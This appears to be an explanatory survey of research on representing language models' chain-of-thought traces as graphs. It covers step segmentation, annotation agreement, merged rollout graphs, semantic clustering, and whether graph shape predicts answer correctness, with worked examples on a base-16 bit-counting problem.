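# Can language models' reasoning traces be mapped as graphs of steps?

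## What would it mean to map reasoning traces as a graph of steps?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a prompt and its final answer. On a mathematics problem, the trace may contain a plan, some arithmetic, an expression of doubt and a second calculation. Running the model again on the same problem produces a different trace, which may differ only in wording or use another method entirely. Several research groups have studied whether the traces from one prompt have enough in common to be drawn as a single graph, with recurring steps as points and the moves between them as arrows.

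Chain of thought started as a prompting technique in 2022, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), and developers soon built it into training. They had a model generate traces, kept the ones that ended in the correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on those. More recent systems receive a reward when a trace leads to a successful outcome. Since the reward depends largely on the outcome, a trace can include many detours and repetitions and still be rewarded.

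### One trace is one draw

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next probabilities from the text with that token added, so each choice affects the probabilities for every later one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) compares a finished text to one path among all those the system could have taken, and proposes that the choice of a single token can make the rest of the text quite different.

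Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, write this formally as

$$T = (A_1, \dots, A_n, Y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the steps, $Y$ is the final answer and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over whole traces. The tilde means "is a random draw from". One complete run of the model, a rollout, gives one such draw. You learn about as much about the distribution from one rollout as you learn about a die from one roll.

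Switching off the randomness often doesn't solve the problem in practice. Under greedy decoding (a "temperature" setting of zero), the procedure always takes the most probable token, so one prompt should give one text. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 greedy completions of a request about the physicist Richard Feynman, which included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to "Queens, New York" and eight to "New York City". The cause was rounding error, which varied with the number of requests the server was handling at once. With arithmetic routines that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts matched.

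The effect is worse in models trained to reason at length, because their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, changed only the hardware and the batch size, and saw the accuracy of one such model vary by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. But even a perfectly repeatable greedy trace would represent the distribution poorly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that greedy decoding keeps one path and discards the others, however much probability they have.

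Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, had usually studied the single forward pass, the computation that yields one token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argued in *Thought Anchors* that this is too fine-grained for a model that takes its own output as input. The traces they studied averaged 4,208 tokens, and so roughly as many forward passes. They instead analyzed how the sentences within a trace depend on each other.

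Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, then objected to relying on a single trace. They studied the collection of traces a model produces for a prompt. Nobody can write down the full distribution of possible traces, but it can be approximated by resampling, which means running the model many times from a chosen point in a trace. In one case study, they generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and sorted the sentences into 32 clusters by meaning.

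The standard way to use such a collection is to take a majority vote on the final answers. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SliceGraph* that this discards information about how the runs share stretches of computation, fork and rejoin, which a graph could keep. They also distinguish graphs of finished traces, which are used only for measurement, from the older use of graphs in methods such as Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts, where the graph steers a model's search for an answer.

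### Two kinds of graph

In mathematics, a graph consists of nodes (points) and edges (links between two points). In a directed graph, each edge has a direction, and a path is a route from node to node that follows those directions. A path that returns to its starting node is a cycle.

In graphs of reasoning traces, the nodes are steps or groups of similar steps. Researchers haven't settled how big a step should be. In a March 2026 talk on their work, Macar and colleagues listed the unit of analysis as one of the things that make reasoning models hard to interpret. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses sentences as steps, but it splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because the first half is a calculation and the second is a plan to check it. Chen and colleagues start a new step every 256 tokens, regardless of content.

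The meaning of the edges matters more than the size of the nodes, and the literature uses one name for two kinds of graph whose edges mean quite different things.

A dependency graph covers one trace. An edge from step 4 to step 9 means that step 9 uses, checks or revises step 4. ReasoningFlow's dependency graphs have 14 types of edge, for relations such as inference, verification and backtracking. All of them run from earlier text to later text, so the graph has no cycles. Liu and colleagues explain that in a cycle, at least one step would have to depend on a step the model had not yet written. Their edges are purely logical. For each step $A_i$, they look for a set of earlier steps, $\sigma(A_i)$, that is enough, together with the problem, to derive $A_i$, but is no longer enough if any step is removed from the set.

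A merged graph combines many rollouts from one prompt. Steps with the same meaning share a node, even if they come from different rollouts. An edge from one step to another means only that the second came directly after the first in at least one rollout. Each rollout is a path from the prompt to an answer.

### A small example

*Thought Anchors* includes a case study on finding how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The real trace has more than sixty sentences. The problem can be solved in two natural ways. The first is to count four bits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, and then subtract one because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is not written. That leaves 19 bits. The second is to convert 66666 from base 16 to decimal, which gives 419,430. This lies between $2^{18}$ (262,144) and $2^{19}$ (524,288), and every number in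 that range has 19 bits.

Here are three invented rollouts, far shorter and tidier than real ones:

1. Five digits at four bits each makes 20. The first 6 is 0110, so the leading zero drops out. Answer: 19.
2. In decimal this is 419,430. That lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so 19 bits. But five digits at four bits each makes 20? Right, the leading zero drops out. Answer: 19.
3. Five digits at four bits each makes 20. Or convert to decimal: 419,430. That lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$. So it isn't 20. Answer: 19.

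Call the recurring steps Count (5 × 4 = 20), Zero (drop the leading zero), Decimal (419,430) and Powers (between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$). Leaving aside the remark "so it isn't 20", which can go with the answer, the rollouts become three paths:

- Rollout 1: Start → Count → Zero → 19
- Rollout 2: Start → Decimal → Powers → Count → Zero → 19
- Rollout 3: Start → Count → Decimal → Powers → 19

The three rollouts can be overlaid to form one graph. Two arrows leave Start, one to Count (two rollouts) and one to Decimal (one rollout). Two arrows leave Count, one to Zero (two rollouts) and one to Decimal (one rollout). Decimal leads only to Powers (two rollouts). Two arrows leave Powers, one to the answer and one back to Count (one rollout each). Zero leads only to the answer (two rollouts). The graph combines the nine steps of text into four nodes between the start and the answer.

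In the dependency graph of rollout 3 alone, no edge joins Count to Decimal, because the conversion to decimal uses the number in the prompt and nothing from the count. An edge does run from Count to the answer, because the last line corrects the 20. The merged graph has an arrow from Count to Decimal and none from Count to the answer. Its arrows show which step came next, so reading them as showing which step followed from which gives the wrong dependency in both places.

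Merging has also produced a path and a cycle that appear in none of the rollouts. The path Start → Decimal → Powers → 19 is a valid solution by plain conversion, but no rollout took it. It joins the first half of rollout 2 to the second half of rollout 3. Count → Decimal → Powers → Count is a cycle, although no rollout visits any node twice.

The extra path reveals something about the model if the model's next step depends only on its current one. Otherwise, the path may be an artefact of how the graph is drawn. If a model that has already written "20" behaves differently on reaching Powers from one that hasn't, a single Powers node hides the difference. *Stochastic CHAOS* builds its graph by merging similar prefixes, the opening parts of traces, instead of single steps. This keeps the history, but two rollouts that begin differently and later do the same calculation no longer share a node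 for that calculation.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with cycles. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) merges repeated steps within a single trace, which affects 10.8% of the nodes. It keeps any resulting cycles as signs of revisiting and verification, whereas Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) break cycles up in *Reasoning Consensus*.

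Their graph is a hybrid of the two kinds. They extract a dependency graph from each of 12 traces and merge equivalent steps across the traces, keeping the logical meaning of the edges. A step's weight increases with the share of traces that contain it and with the weights of its premises, so the weighting only works if no step can end up among its own premises. In one tax-law question, the traces split six to six on the answer. In the merged graph, the wrong answer depended on a miscalculation that only two traces contained, and the weights favoured the right answer.

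### Five tests

A clustering program will return a graph for any set of texts, so getting a graph is not evidence that reasoning traces have structure. Five tests determine whether the traces are structured enough to map.

1. People or programs can identify the steps reliably: given the same traces, two of them find much the same steps and group them in much the same way.
2. The graph is stable. More rollouts thicken the arrows that are already there and seldom add new nodes.
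3. The graph compresses the text without losing what matters, which of course depends on what the reader wants to know.
4. It predicts something about new traces, such as the answer that a half-finished one will reach, better than a guess made without it.
5. Its edges correspond to real influence, so that a change in the earlier step would change the later one.

A graph can easily pass some of these tests and fail the rest. If every sentence of every rollout goes into one node called "works on the problem", annotators will agree completely, a thousand more rollouts will not change the graph, and the compression is enormous, but the graph predicts nothing beyond the model's average score. If every sentence gets its own node, no information is lost, but nothing is compressed and the graph grows with each new rollout. Any useful graph falls somewhere between these extremes, at a level of detail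 its maker has chosen.

Anyone who claims that a graph has converged needs to specify what they counted, because two features of the same graph can stabilize at different rates. Chen and colleagues used 64 rollouts for each problem and model. Nearly all the regions of internal activity that the rollouts visited had appeared after about 32. The number of process families, which are groups of rollouts that pass through similar regions, was still growing at 64, although 64 rollouts already gave 95.0% of the family coverage found with 256.

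ReasoningFlow shows that annotators can agree on how a trace's steps connect even when those connections don't match the influence measured inside the model. Pairs of annotators independently labelled 31 traces, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.89 for node types and 0.92 for edges. They all worked from a segmentation that one person had made beforehand, so these figures don't measure agreement on where one step ends and the next begins. Lee and colleagues then blocked the model's access to one step and measured how much its predictions for a later step changed. This measure of influence recovered the annotators' edges no better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours.

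Liu and colleagues have an equation for this gap. Let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each step,

$$I(A_i; A_{\le i-1} \mid q) = I(A_i; \sigma(A_i) \mid q) + I(A_i; A_{\le i-1} \setminus \sigma(A_i) \mid q, \sigma(A_i))$$

The left side is everything that the earlier steps contribute to the model's prediction of step $i$. The first term on the right is the part from steps with an arrow into step $i$, and the second is what the rest of the trace adds. When the second term is large, a reader can verify the logic of every arrow and still miss much of what the prediction depended on.

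A step that predicts the answer doesn't necessarily influence it either. If we add a fourth invented rollout that stops at Count and answers 20, every rollout that visits Zero still ends in 19, so that node now predicts the answer perfectly. But rollout 2 had reached 19 by conversion before it got to the leading zero, so it would presumably have answered 19 anyway. To find out, we would have to replace the leading-zero sentence and resample to see whether the answers shift. A step can also influence the answer without predicting whether it is right. If every rollout, right or wrong, contained the step "each base-16 digit takes four bits", its node wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if the model could not have done the count without it.

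## Does a single trace have a structure that can be drawn and measured?

Human readers can agree closely on how the steps of a single trace connect. The main evidence is the set of agreement figures in the previous section, which come from the ReasoningFlow labelling scheme. The strength of that evidence depends on which decisions the annotators had to make themselves and which had already been made for them.

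### Labelling a trace by hand

Lee and colleagues label each step by function, using eight labels. Reasoning steps derive something new from earlier steps, Planning steps set out what the model will do next, and Reflection steps comment on earlier ones ("This is confusing"). The other five labels are special cases of Reasoning: Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion. A Conclusion is any answer the model puts forward, even one it later withdraws. The prompt has a separate label, Context.

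The 14 edge types record how a later step relates to an earlier one. For each step, annotators look for the smallest set of earlier steps that accounts for it. Here is an invented trace on the base-16 problem from the previous section, with labels that follow the annotation guide:

| Step | Text | Node type | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each base-16 digit takes four bits, | Fact | none |
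| 2 | so five digits take 20. | Reasoning | *infer* from step 1 and the prompt |
| 3 | Let me double-check by converting to decimal. | Planning | *verify* from step 2 |
| 4 | 66666 is 419,430, | Reasoning | *execute* from step 3, *infer* from the prompt |
| 5 | which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so it has 19 bits, not 20. | Reasoning | *infer* from step 4, *attack* from step 2 |
| 6 | That makes sense. | Reflection | *positive* from step 5 |
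| 7 | Answer: 19. | Conclusion | *infer* from step 5 |

Edges follow the order of the text, so the *attack* edge runs from the mistake to the correction. If the model reached 19 again by a second method, a *support* edge would join the two results, but if it only repeated the number, the edge would be *restate*.

Four of the paper's authors annotated the traces used for the agreement figures, which came from mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Both figures are above 0.8, a level researchers usually treat as reliable. The edge figure covers 122,630 pairs of steps, nearly all of them unconnected, but alpha corrects for chance agreement, so these easy pairs don't inflate it by themselves. The annotators disagreed most often about whether a step counted as Reasoning or something else. For example, one labeled "we can use the midpoint formula" Reasoning and another labeled it Planning.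 Disagreements about nodes often led to disagreements about edges, because an *infer* edge starts from a Reasoning step and an *execute* edge starts from a Planning step.

People who devised a scheme together will probably apply it the same way, but there is a little evidence that outsiders can too. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, which introduced the CoT2Graph system, one author and one outside participant each sorted the same 95 pairs of steps into five relations or "none". They chose the same label for 84% of the pairs, and their Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.81. However, the pairs came from only three traces, and the scheme is much simpler than ReasoningFlow's.

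In both studies someone else had already divided the text into steps, which may be the harder part. When Lee and colleagues compared a language model's divisions with a person's, 95.6% of the mismatches were sentences that one had split and the other had left whole. They judged, by inspection, that this barely changed the shape of the graph. The CoT2Graph team tried to find the boundaries with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, but none of several methods gave boundaries stable enough to use. The embeddings often reflected sentence length and stock phrases more than the content of the reasoning. The team instead split traces at words such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", and 91.5% of the resulting steps matched a language model's division of the same text. A merged graph of many rollouts has the same problem, since steps can only be matched after the text has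 been divided.

### What 1,260 machine-labelled traces look like

Labelling by hand is slow, so Lee and colleagues used language models to label the larger collection. They scored candidate models against the human labels with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that it finds. The best F1 was 0.865 for nodes and 0.646 for edges. On the alpha scale, the best edge model reached 0.68, compared with 0.92 for the humans. One person then corrected 30 of the machine-labelled traces, and F1 for edges against the corrected versions was 0.869. However, accepting an existing label is easier than producing the same one independently. The stronger edge model repeatedly failed on 289 traces, so a weaker one (F1 0.583) labelled them instead.

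Many edges in the large collection are therefore wrong or missing, so its statistics are more trustworthy when they don't depend on individual edges.

The collection has one trace from each of five models for each of 252 questions. The questions comprise 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, and 24 debating motions. Three of the models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b) produce long reasoning traces, while Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 are conventional chat models. QwQ's traces on the mathematics problems averaged 455.6 steps, and Qwen2.5's on the debating motions averaged 29.2. Despite this range, the average number of incoming edges per step stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 for every combination of model and dataset. This average doesn't seem to rise with trace length. The instruction to find the smallest sufficient set keeps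 it low, but would not prevent such a rise.

Each step may have few sources, but they are not always close to it. Lee and colleagues would have had to delete about 42.6% of the edges to turn the graphs into the kind of tree that linguists draw for ordinary prose, in which no two edges cross.

They also compared models by counting triplets, each made up of a node type, an edge type and another node type. For example, Reasoning–*verify*–Planning marks the start of a check. They measured the difference between two models' triplet counts with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.083 between the conventional models Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.010 between their reasoning counterparts, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Training for long reasoning seems to have made the two model families write in much the same way. The counts depended more on the subject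 than on the model, with chains of deduction more common in mathematics and repeated confirmation of an answer more common in science. Because triplets capture only small patterns, two traces could have identical counts while solving a problem by different methods.

The most useful result from Lee and colleagues is that 79.6% of erroneous Reasoning steps in the three reasoning models did not feed into the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% into a wrong one. A language model judged whether each step was correct, and Lee and colleagues then followed the edges from the wrong ones. Step 2 in the table above is an error that did not feed into the answer, because no *infer* edge leaves it.

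The 79.6% is the plain average of six rates of unused errors, one for each model and dataset, ranging from 63.9% to 89.3%. Pooling all the errors gives about 83%. An edge missing from the machine labels would make a used error look unused, but two checks support the result. When a different language model relabelled DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of unused errors was 89.7%, compared with 89.3% before, although the share of errors leading to wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Lee and colleagues also inspected 30 unused errors and attributed only 10% of them to a missing edge. In most of the rest, the model had abandoned the approach or corrected itself within a few steps. The judge of correctness was less reliable, as about a fifth of the errors it flagged were not errors.

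A reader who spots a mistake in a long trace therefore can't conclude much about the answer. The model's own comments are slightly more informative. In the reasoning models, steps that received a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps that received a negative one, though the gap was smaller when the second language model did the labelling.

These graphs and measurements describe the text of the trace. As the previous section noted, blocking the model's access to a step shows different dependencies between steps.

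### Can a program spot a wrong answer from the shape alone?

A more demanding test is whether a program can tell right answers from wrong ones using only the graph, without the text. Longer traces are more often wrong, perhaps because harder questions take longer, so the graph has to predict correctness better than a token count does.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, turned traces into trees. Their system, LCoT2Tree, has a language model condense the trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps. It then cuts the full trace at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the language model matches each piece to one or more steps of the sketch. The step number sets the piece's depth in the tree. A piece that goes deeper than the one before becomes its child. If a piece returns to an earlier step, it starts a new branch from the latest piece one level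 above. The language model also labels each piece as a continuation, an exploration, a backtrack or a check.

The trees go into a graph neural network, a classifier that repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then averages over all the nodes to predict whether a response was right. Jiang and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 67% to 72% using length alone and 71% to 77% using the trees, depending on the model that wrote the traces. Using the trees instead of length raised accuracy by 15 points for one model on a broad knowledge test, but by almost nothing for another on programming.

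This comparison probably makes the trees look better than they are. Each node includes a running token count, so the classifier can use length as well as shape. The collection also has several responses to the same question (16 for each programming problem), and the paper describes no step to keep responses to one question from appearing in both the training and test data. If they do, a classifier could score well by recognizing what traces on a particular hard question tend to look like. The sketch was also made by a language model that processed the trace's text and was instructed to leave out redundant and mistaken steps, so its judgments about the content can affect the shape.

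CoT2Graph draws a graph instead of a tree. A small language model reads every pair of steps and assigns a relation and a strength from 0 to 10. The classifier receives the positions of the steps, the numbers of edges, the relations and the strengths, but none of the words. On GPQA, its accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree method of Jiang and colleagues | CoT2Graph |
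|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

The gain over length alone is between 3.4 and 7.8 points. CoT2Graph tested where it comes from by removing one ingredient at a time for the 7B DeepSeek model. When the edges stayed but lost their relation labels, accuracy fell to 66.1%, level with length alone. A classifier that averaged all the node and edge features, ignoring which step connected to which, reached 68.4%. Connections without labels therefore add almost nothing here. Most of the improvement depends on knowing what kinds of links a trace contains, which a language model had to identify by reading the text.

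Accuracy also looks better than it should when right and wrong answers are not equally common. Macro F1, which gives the two classes equal weight, was 62.0% for the 7B DeepSeek model, 58.2% for the 14B one and 51.5% for MiMo. Random guessing would score about 50%. These scores suggest a weak signal, and barely any for MiMo.

The studies don't agree on what a good shape is, either. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, associate success with dense, branching graphs. They have a language model group a trace's paragraphs into steps, then ask it repeatedly whether each step supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each later one, and keep the links on which the repeated answers mostly agree. For a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges, their exploration density is

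$$\rho_E = \frac{|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Their branching ratio is the share of steps with more than one outgoing edge, and their convergence ratio is the share with more than one incoming edge. All three correlate with accuracy at about 0.68.

This correlation compares nine averages, for three models under three styles of prompt, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds next to the results above. Recalculating it from those nine averages alone gives the same figure. Bigger models had denser graphs and better scores, and adding worked examples to the prompt lowered both. You can't tell from either pattern whether the denser of two traces by the same model, on the same prompt, is more likely to be right. Density also depends on length. If each step has one or two sources however long the trace is, as in ReasoningFlow, density must fall as steps are added.

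In CoT2Graph's results, by contrast, steps that combine many earlier lines of reasoning are associated with wrong answers, while early planning steps are associated with right ones. Jiang and colleagues found both too much branching and too little in failed traces. These findings could all be true for different models and different ways of drawing the graph, but they don't give a general rule for telling good reasoning from bad.

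CoT2Graph's results on individual steps help to explain why a graph's shape is of so little use. When a version of the classifier was used to predict the labels that another language model had given to each step, it recognized 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, but only 7.9% of hallucinated steps, meaning those with a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. Redundancy is a relation between a step and its neighbours, so it affects the graph, while an arithmetic error usually doesn't. If step 4 in the table above gave the decimal value as 219,430, the trace would arrive at the wrong answer, 18 bits, but every node and edge could stay in place.

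A weak signal can still be useful for choosing among several traces. CoT2Graph generated five responses to each of 600 questions and tested its classifier on questions it had not trained on. Choosing a response at random gave the right answer 43.2% of the time, and using the classifier to choose raised this to 54.5%. Choosing a correct response whenever there was one would have given 68.3%. The comparison left out the simplest method, a majority vote, which Jiang and colleagues included in theirs. On difficult mathematics problems with ten responses each, the vote scored 80.4% for one model, compared with 66.0% for the single response with the best-scoring tree. Weighting the votes by tree score raised the result to 82.5% for that model but made no difference for a second one.

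### Checking each claim against a puzzle

In most of this work, one language model decides whether another's steps are correct. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using logic puzzles on a grid. Each node in its graphs is a single claim, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and a program that knows the rules and the solution checks it. The edges are much less trustworthy, because they still come from a language model, which looks for the rule and the earlier claims behind each new claim. When the researchers inspected 200 of these inferences, they found 75.5% fully correct, counting even one missing premise as a failure.

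Berdoz and colleagues use the graphs to measure how directly a trace heads for the solution. Imagine pouring equal amounts of water into every claim that has no premises. The water runs along the edges, dividing equally wherever several leave a claim, until it reaches claims that lead nowhere. Some claims will have had a lot of water pass through them and others very little. The entropy $H$ of these amounts is high when the flow is spread evenly over many claims and low when a few claims carry most of it. With $|V|$ claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ in the shortest complete statement of the solution, the efficiency is

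$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

Efficiency is 0 when flow is spread evenly over the whole graph, which gives $H = \log|V|$, and 1 when flow is as concentrated as the solution. Suppose a graph has 64 claims, the solution needs 4, and the flow is as spread out as it would be over 16 claims with equal flow. Using base-2 logarithms, the efficiency is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), or 0.5.

Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05), so it measures something that length doesn't. It correlated modestly with the share of correct claims (about 0.35). The number of claims correlated more strongly with that share (−0.67), probably because harder puzzles produce both bigger graphs and more mistakes. Longer traces mostly contained more checking relative to the part of the graph that led to the solution.

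The paper graphs two traces in which Qwen3 235B correctly solved the same puzzle. One graph is compact, while the other sprawls over many claims that contribute little. Either graph alone, however carefully drawn, would have given a misleading idea of how the model usually approaches that puzzle.

### Raw traces and summaries

All of these methods need the trace itself, which developers of closed models often withhold. Berdoz and colleagues tested GPT-5's accuracy on their puzzles but, for this reason, drew no graphs for it. Their graphs come from Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and read their full traces. ReasoningFlow and CoT2Graph also rely on open-weight models. Lee and colleagues expect other reasoning models to have similar structures, since the three they studied did, but they acknowledge that closed models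 might behave differently.

Some closed models provide a summary instead of the raw trace, so a graph made from their output maps the summary rather than the trace. A good summary leaves out repetition, dead ends and most of the checking, which these graphs are meant to measure.

The problem may already have affected one comparison. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, measured waste in the traces of 21 models on 896 questions. They draw an edge from each step to the next, then add shortcuts past steps that the model later corrected and past checks that only confirmed what it had. A language model reads the possible routes to a correct answer, shortest first, and stops at the first one that is enough to derive the answer. The redundancy ratio is the share of steps that are not on this route:

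$$R = \frac{|V| - L_{\text{eff}}}{|V|}$$

where $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps on the route. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 149.8 steps with 12.4 on the route, and a redundancy ratio of 0.780. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 21.5 steps, 9.1 on the route and a ratio of 0.336. The essential part of a trace seems to be about the same size in both models, while the amount of text around it differs enormously. Of course, the shortest route is only visible afterwards, and the model may have needed some of the detours to find it.

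Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest ratio among the closed and open-weight models, 0.333. But its traces averaged 4,160 tokens and only 10.7 steps, or about 390 tokens per step, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-R1. Two other Gemini models had more than 270 tokens per step, while the remaining closed and open-weight models had between about 20 and 80. The most likely explanation is that Google's interface gave Li and colleagues summaries of the traces but token counts for the full, hidden traces. If so, the Gemini models' apparent efficiency reflects the summaries more than the reasoning.

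The agreement among ReasoningFlow's annotators shows that raw traces are readable sentence by sentence, but following one from start to finish is harder. Li and colleagues show DeepSeek-R1 working out how many minutes will pass after 3:52 before a phone next displays a time with the digits 2, 3 and 5. The arithmetic takes one line, but the model returns several times to whether the phone would show 3:52 or 03:52, and does so again after finding the answer, 91.

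## How are hundreds of traces on one prompt merged into one graph?

DeepSeek-R1 repeated its thought about how the phone would display 3:52 several times in different words. Such repeats also occur across traces, since every run starts from the same prompt. Semantic step clustering groups similar short pieces of text from hundreds of traces, and each group becomes a node in one merged graph.

The method's developers tried it mostly on short puzzles, where they expected the clearest structure. One puzzle asks how many holes the two halves of a bagel have after a vertical cut. Another asks how many of seven waffles you must eat before the rest fit unbroken into a small box. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b produced nearly all the traces.

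### From 1,000 rollouts to one graph

The researchers begin with 1,000 rollouts of one model on one prompt and cut each trace into chunks. A single sentence can contain several ideas. For example, "Five digits make 20 bits, but the first 6 is 0110, so it's 19" contains a count, a fact and a provisional answer, so few other sentences would match the whole of it well. The researchers therefore wrote a decision tree by hand to decide where to cut, with extra rules for passages that contain calculations. A typical chunk states one new fact, performs one algebraic manipulation, checks one condition or restates part of the question.

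An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers. For two such lists $x$ and $y$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "1 + 2 = 3" and "2 + 1 = 3" should get a high score.

At the start of the clustering, every chunk is a cluster of its own. The algorithm scores each pair of clusters $X$ and $Y$ by their least similar pair of chunks:

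$$s(X, Y) = \min_{x \in X,\; y \in Y} \cos(x, y)$$

The procedure merges the two clusters with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no two clusters score 0.75 or more. It is greedy, meaning it takes the best merge available each time and never undoes one. At the end, any two chunks in the same cluster have a similarity of at least 0.75.

This rule gets stricter as clusters grow. If 1,000 chunks express the same step, they form 499,500 pairs, and a single pair below 0.75 keeps them from forming one cluster. Common steps will therefore tend to end up in several clusters. To rejoin them, the researchers look at pairs of clusters that are still separate although their average similarity is above 0.75. They use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether the two clusters belong together, based on a few representative sentences from each. Using the model on every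 pair of chunks would cost far too much, because 1,000 traces with about 33 chunks each contain more than 500 million pairs.

GPT-4o-mini's decisions can be inconsistent. It might match cluster X with Y and Y with Z, but reject X with Z. The researchers therefore treat its decisions as votes. They build a temporary network in which each cluster is a point and each approved merge is a link, then run Leiden community detection, an algorithm that divides a network into densely linked groups. They accept groups that have at least half of all their possible links, and found that requiring every link was too strict. Five clusters linked in a chain, for example, would not qualify because they have only four of ten possible links.

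The last stage is simple. A program replaces each chunk with its cluster and joins consecutive clusters by an edge.

### Semantic drift

The first version of the method had looser rules. It merged any two chunks whose similarity was high enough, then joined two clusters whenever GPT-4o-mini approved. This failed because some of the resulting clusters combined unrelated ideas. They formed chains in which each chunk resembled the next but the first and last had little in common, a problem the researchers call semantic drift.

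Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.75. Chunks A and B have a similarity of 0.8, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.5.

If the algorithm compares clusters by their most similar pair, it merges A with B, then adds C because B and C have a similarity of 0.8. A and C now share a node despite their similarity of 0.5. If it compares clusters by their least similar pair, it still merges A with B but leaves C out, because A and C have a similarity of only 0.5. The average similarity between C and the cluster of A and B is 0.65, also below 0.75, so GPT-4o-mini never evaluates the merge.

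Under the nearest-pair rule, A and C could have been even further apart. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Two such angles can add up to 74°, which gives a similarity of 0.28. With a fourth chunk in the chain, the similarity between the ends can fall to −0.35. 1,000 rollouts contain plenty of in-between sentences that can form such chains.

However, the stricter rule makes the boundaries between neighbouring clusters somewhat arbitrary, even when every cluster is coherent. B is exactly as similar to C as it is to A, so the algorithm could just as well have grouped B with C and left A alone. Exact ties must be rare in real data, but a difference as small as 0.80 versus 0.81 would determine which cluster B joins, and therefore where the edges into and out of B attach.

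Counting GPT-4o-mini's votes can also bring back some drift. A chain of $n$ clusters has $n - 1$ of its $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, or $2/n$ of them. Chains of three or four clusters therefore still meet the requirement of one half, while longer ones don't.

CoT2Graph, described in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, groups any two steps connected by a chain of "repetition" links, as the failed version did. This is probably less risky within a single trace, which has far fewer sentences that could link unrelated steps.

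Parulekar and colleagues merge steps across 12 traces. They cluster steps by average similarity with a threshold of 0.55, so A, B and C would start in the same cluster because C's average of 0.65 is high enough. A language model then reads each cluster and splits it if its members make different claims.

This difference matters because in semantic step clustering the language model can join clusters but cannot divide them, so any steps the embeddings wrongly merge at 0.75 or above stay merged in the graph. In mathematics, the obvious risk is merging steps that differ only in their numbers. "It lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$" and "it lies between $2^{17}$ and $2^{18}$" are nearly identical, but only one of them leads to the right number of bits. When Parulekar and colleagues left out the language model's check, their graphs merged steps that made the same computation with different numbers.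 The accuracy of the answers they drew from the graphs fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, below the 68.9% for a simple majority vote. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.75 for the least similar pair should prevent more of these errors than requiring an average of 0.55, but sentences that differ by one digit can easily score above both thresholds.

### How much smaller is the graph?

Across the six puzzles in the researchers' test set, the traces averaged 316 tokens and passed through an average of 33 nodes each. The text of the traces took up about a megabyte per puzzle, 35 times as much as the graphs, which averaged 28.78 kilobytes.

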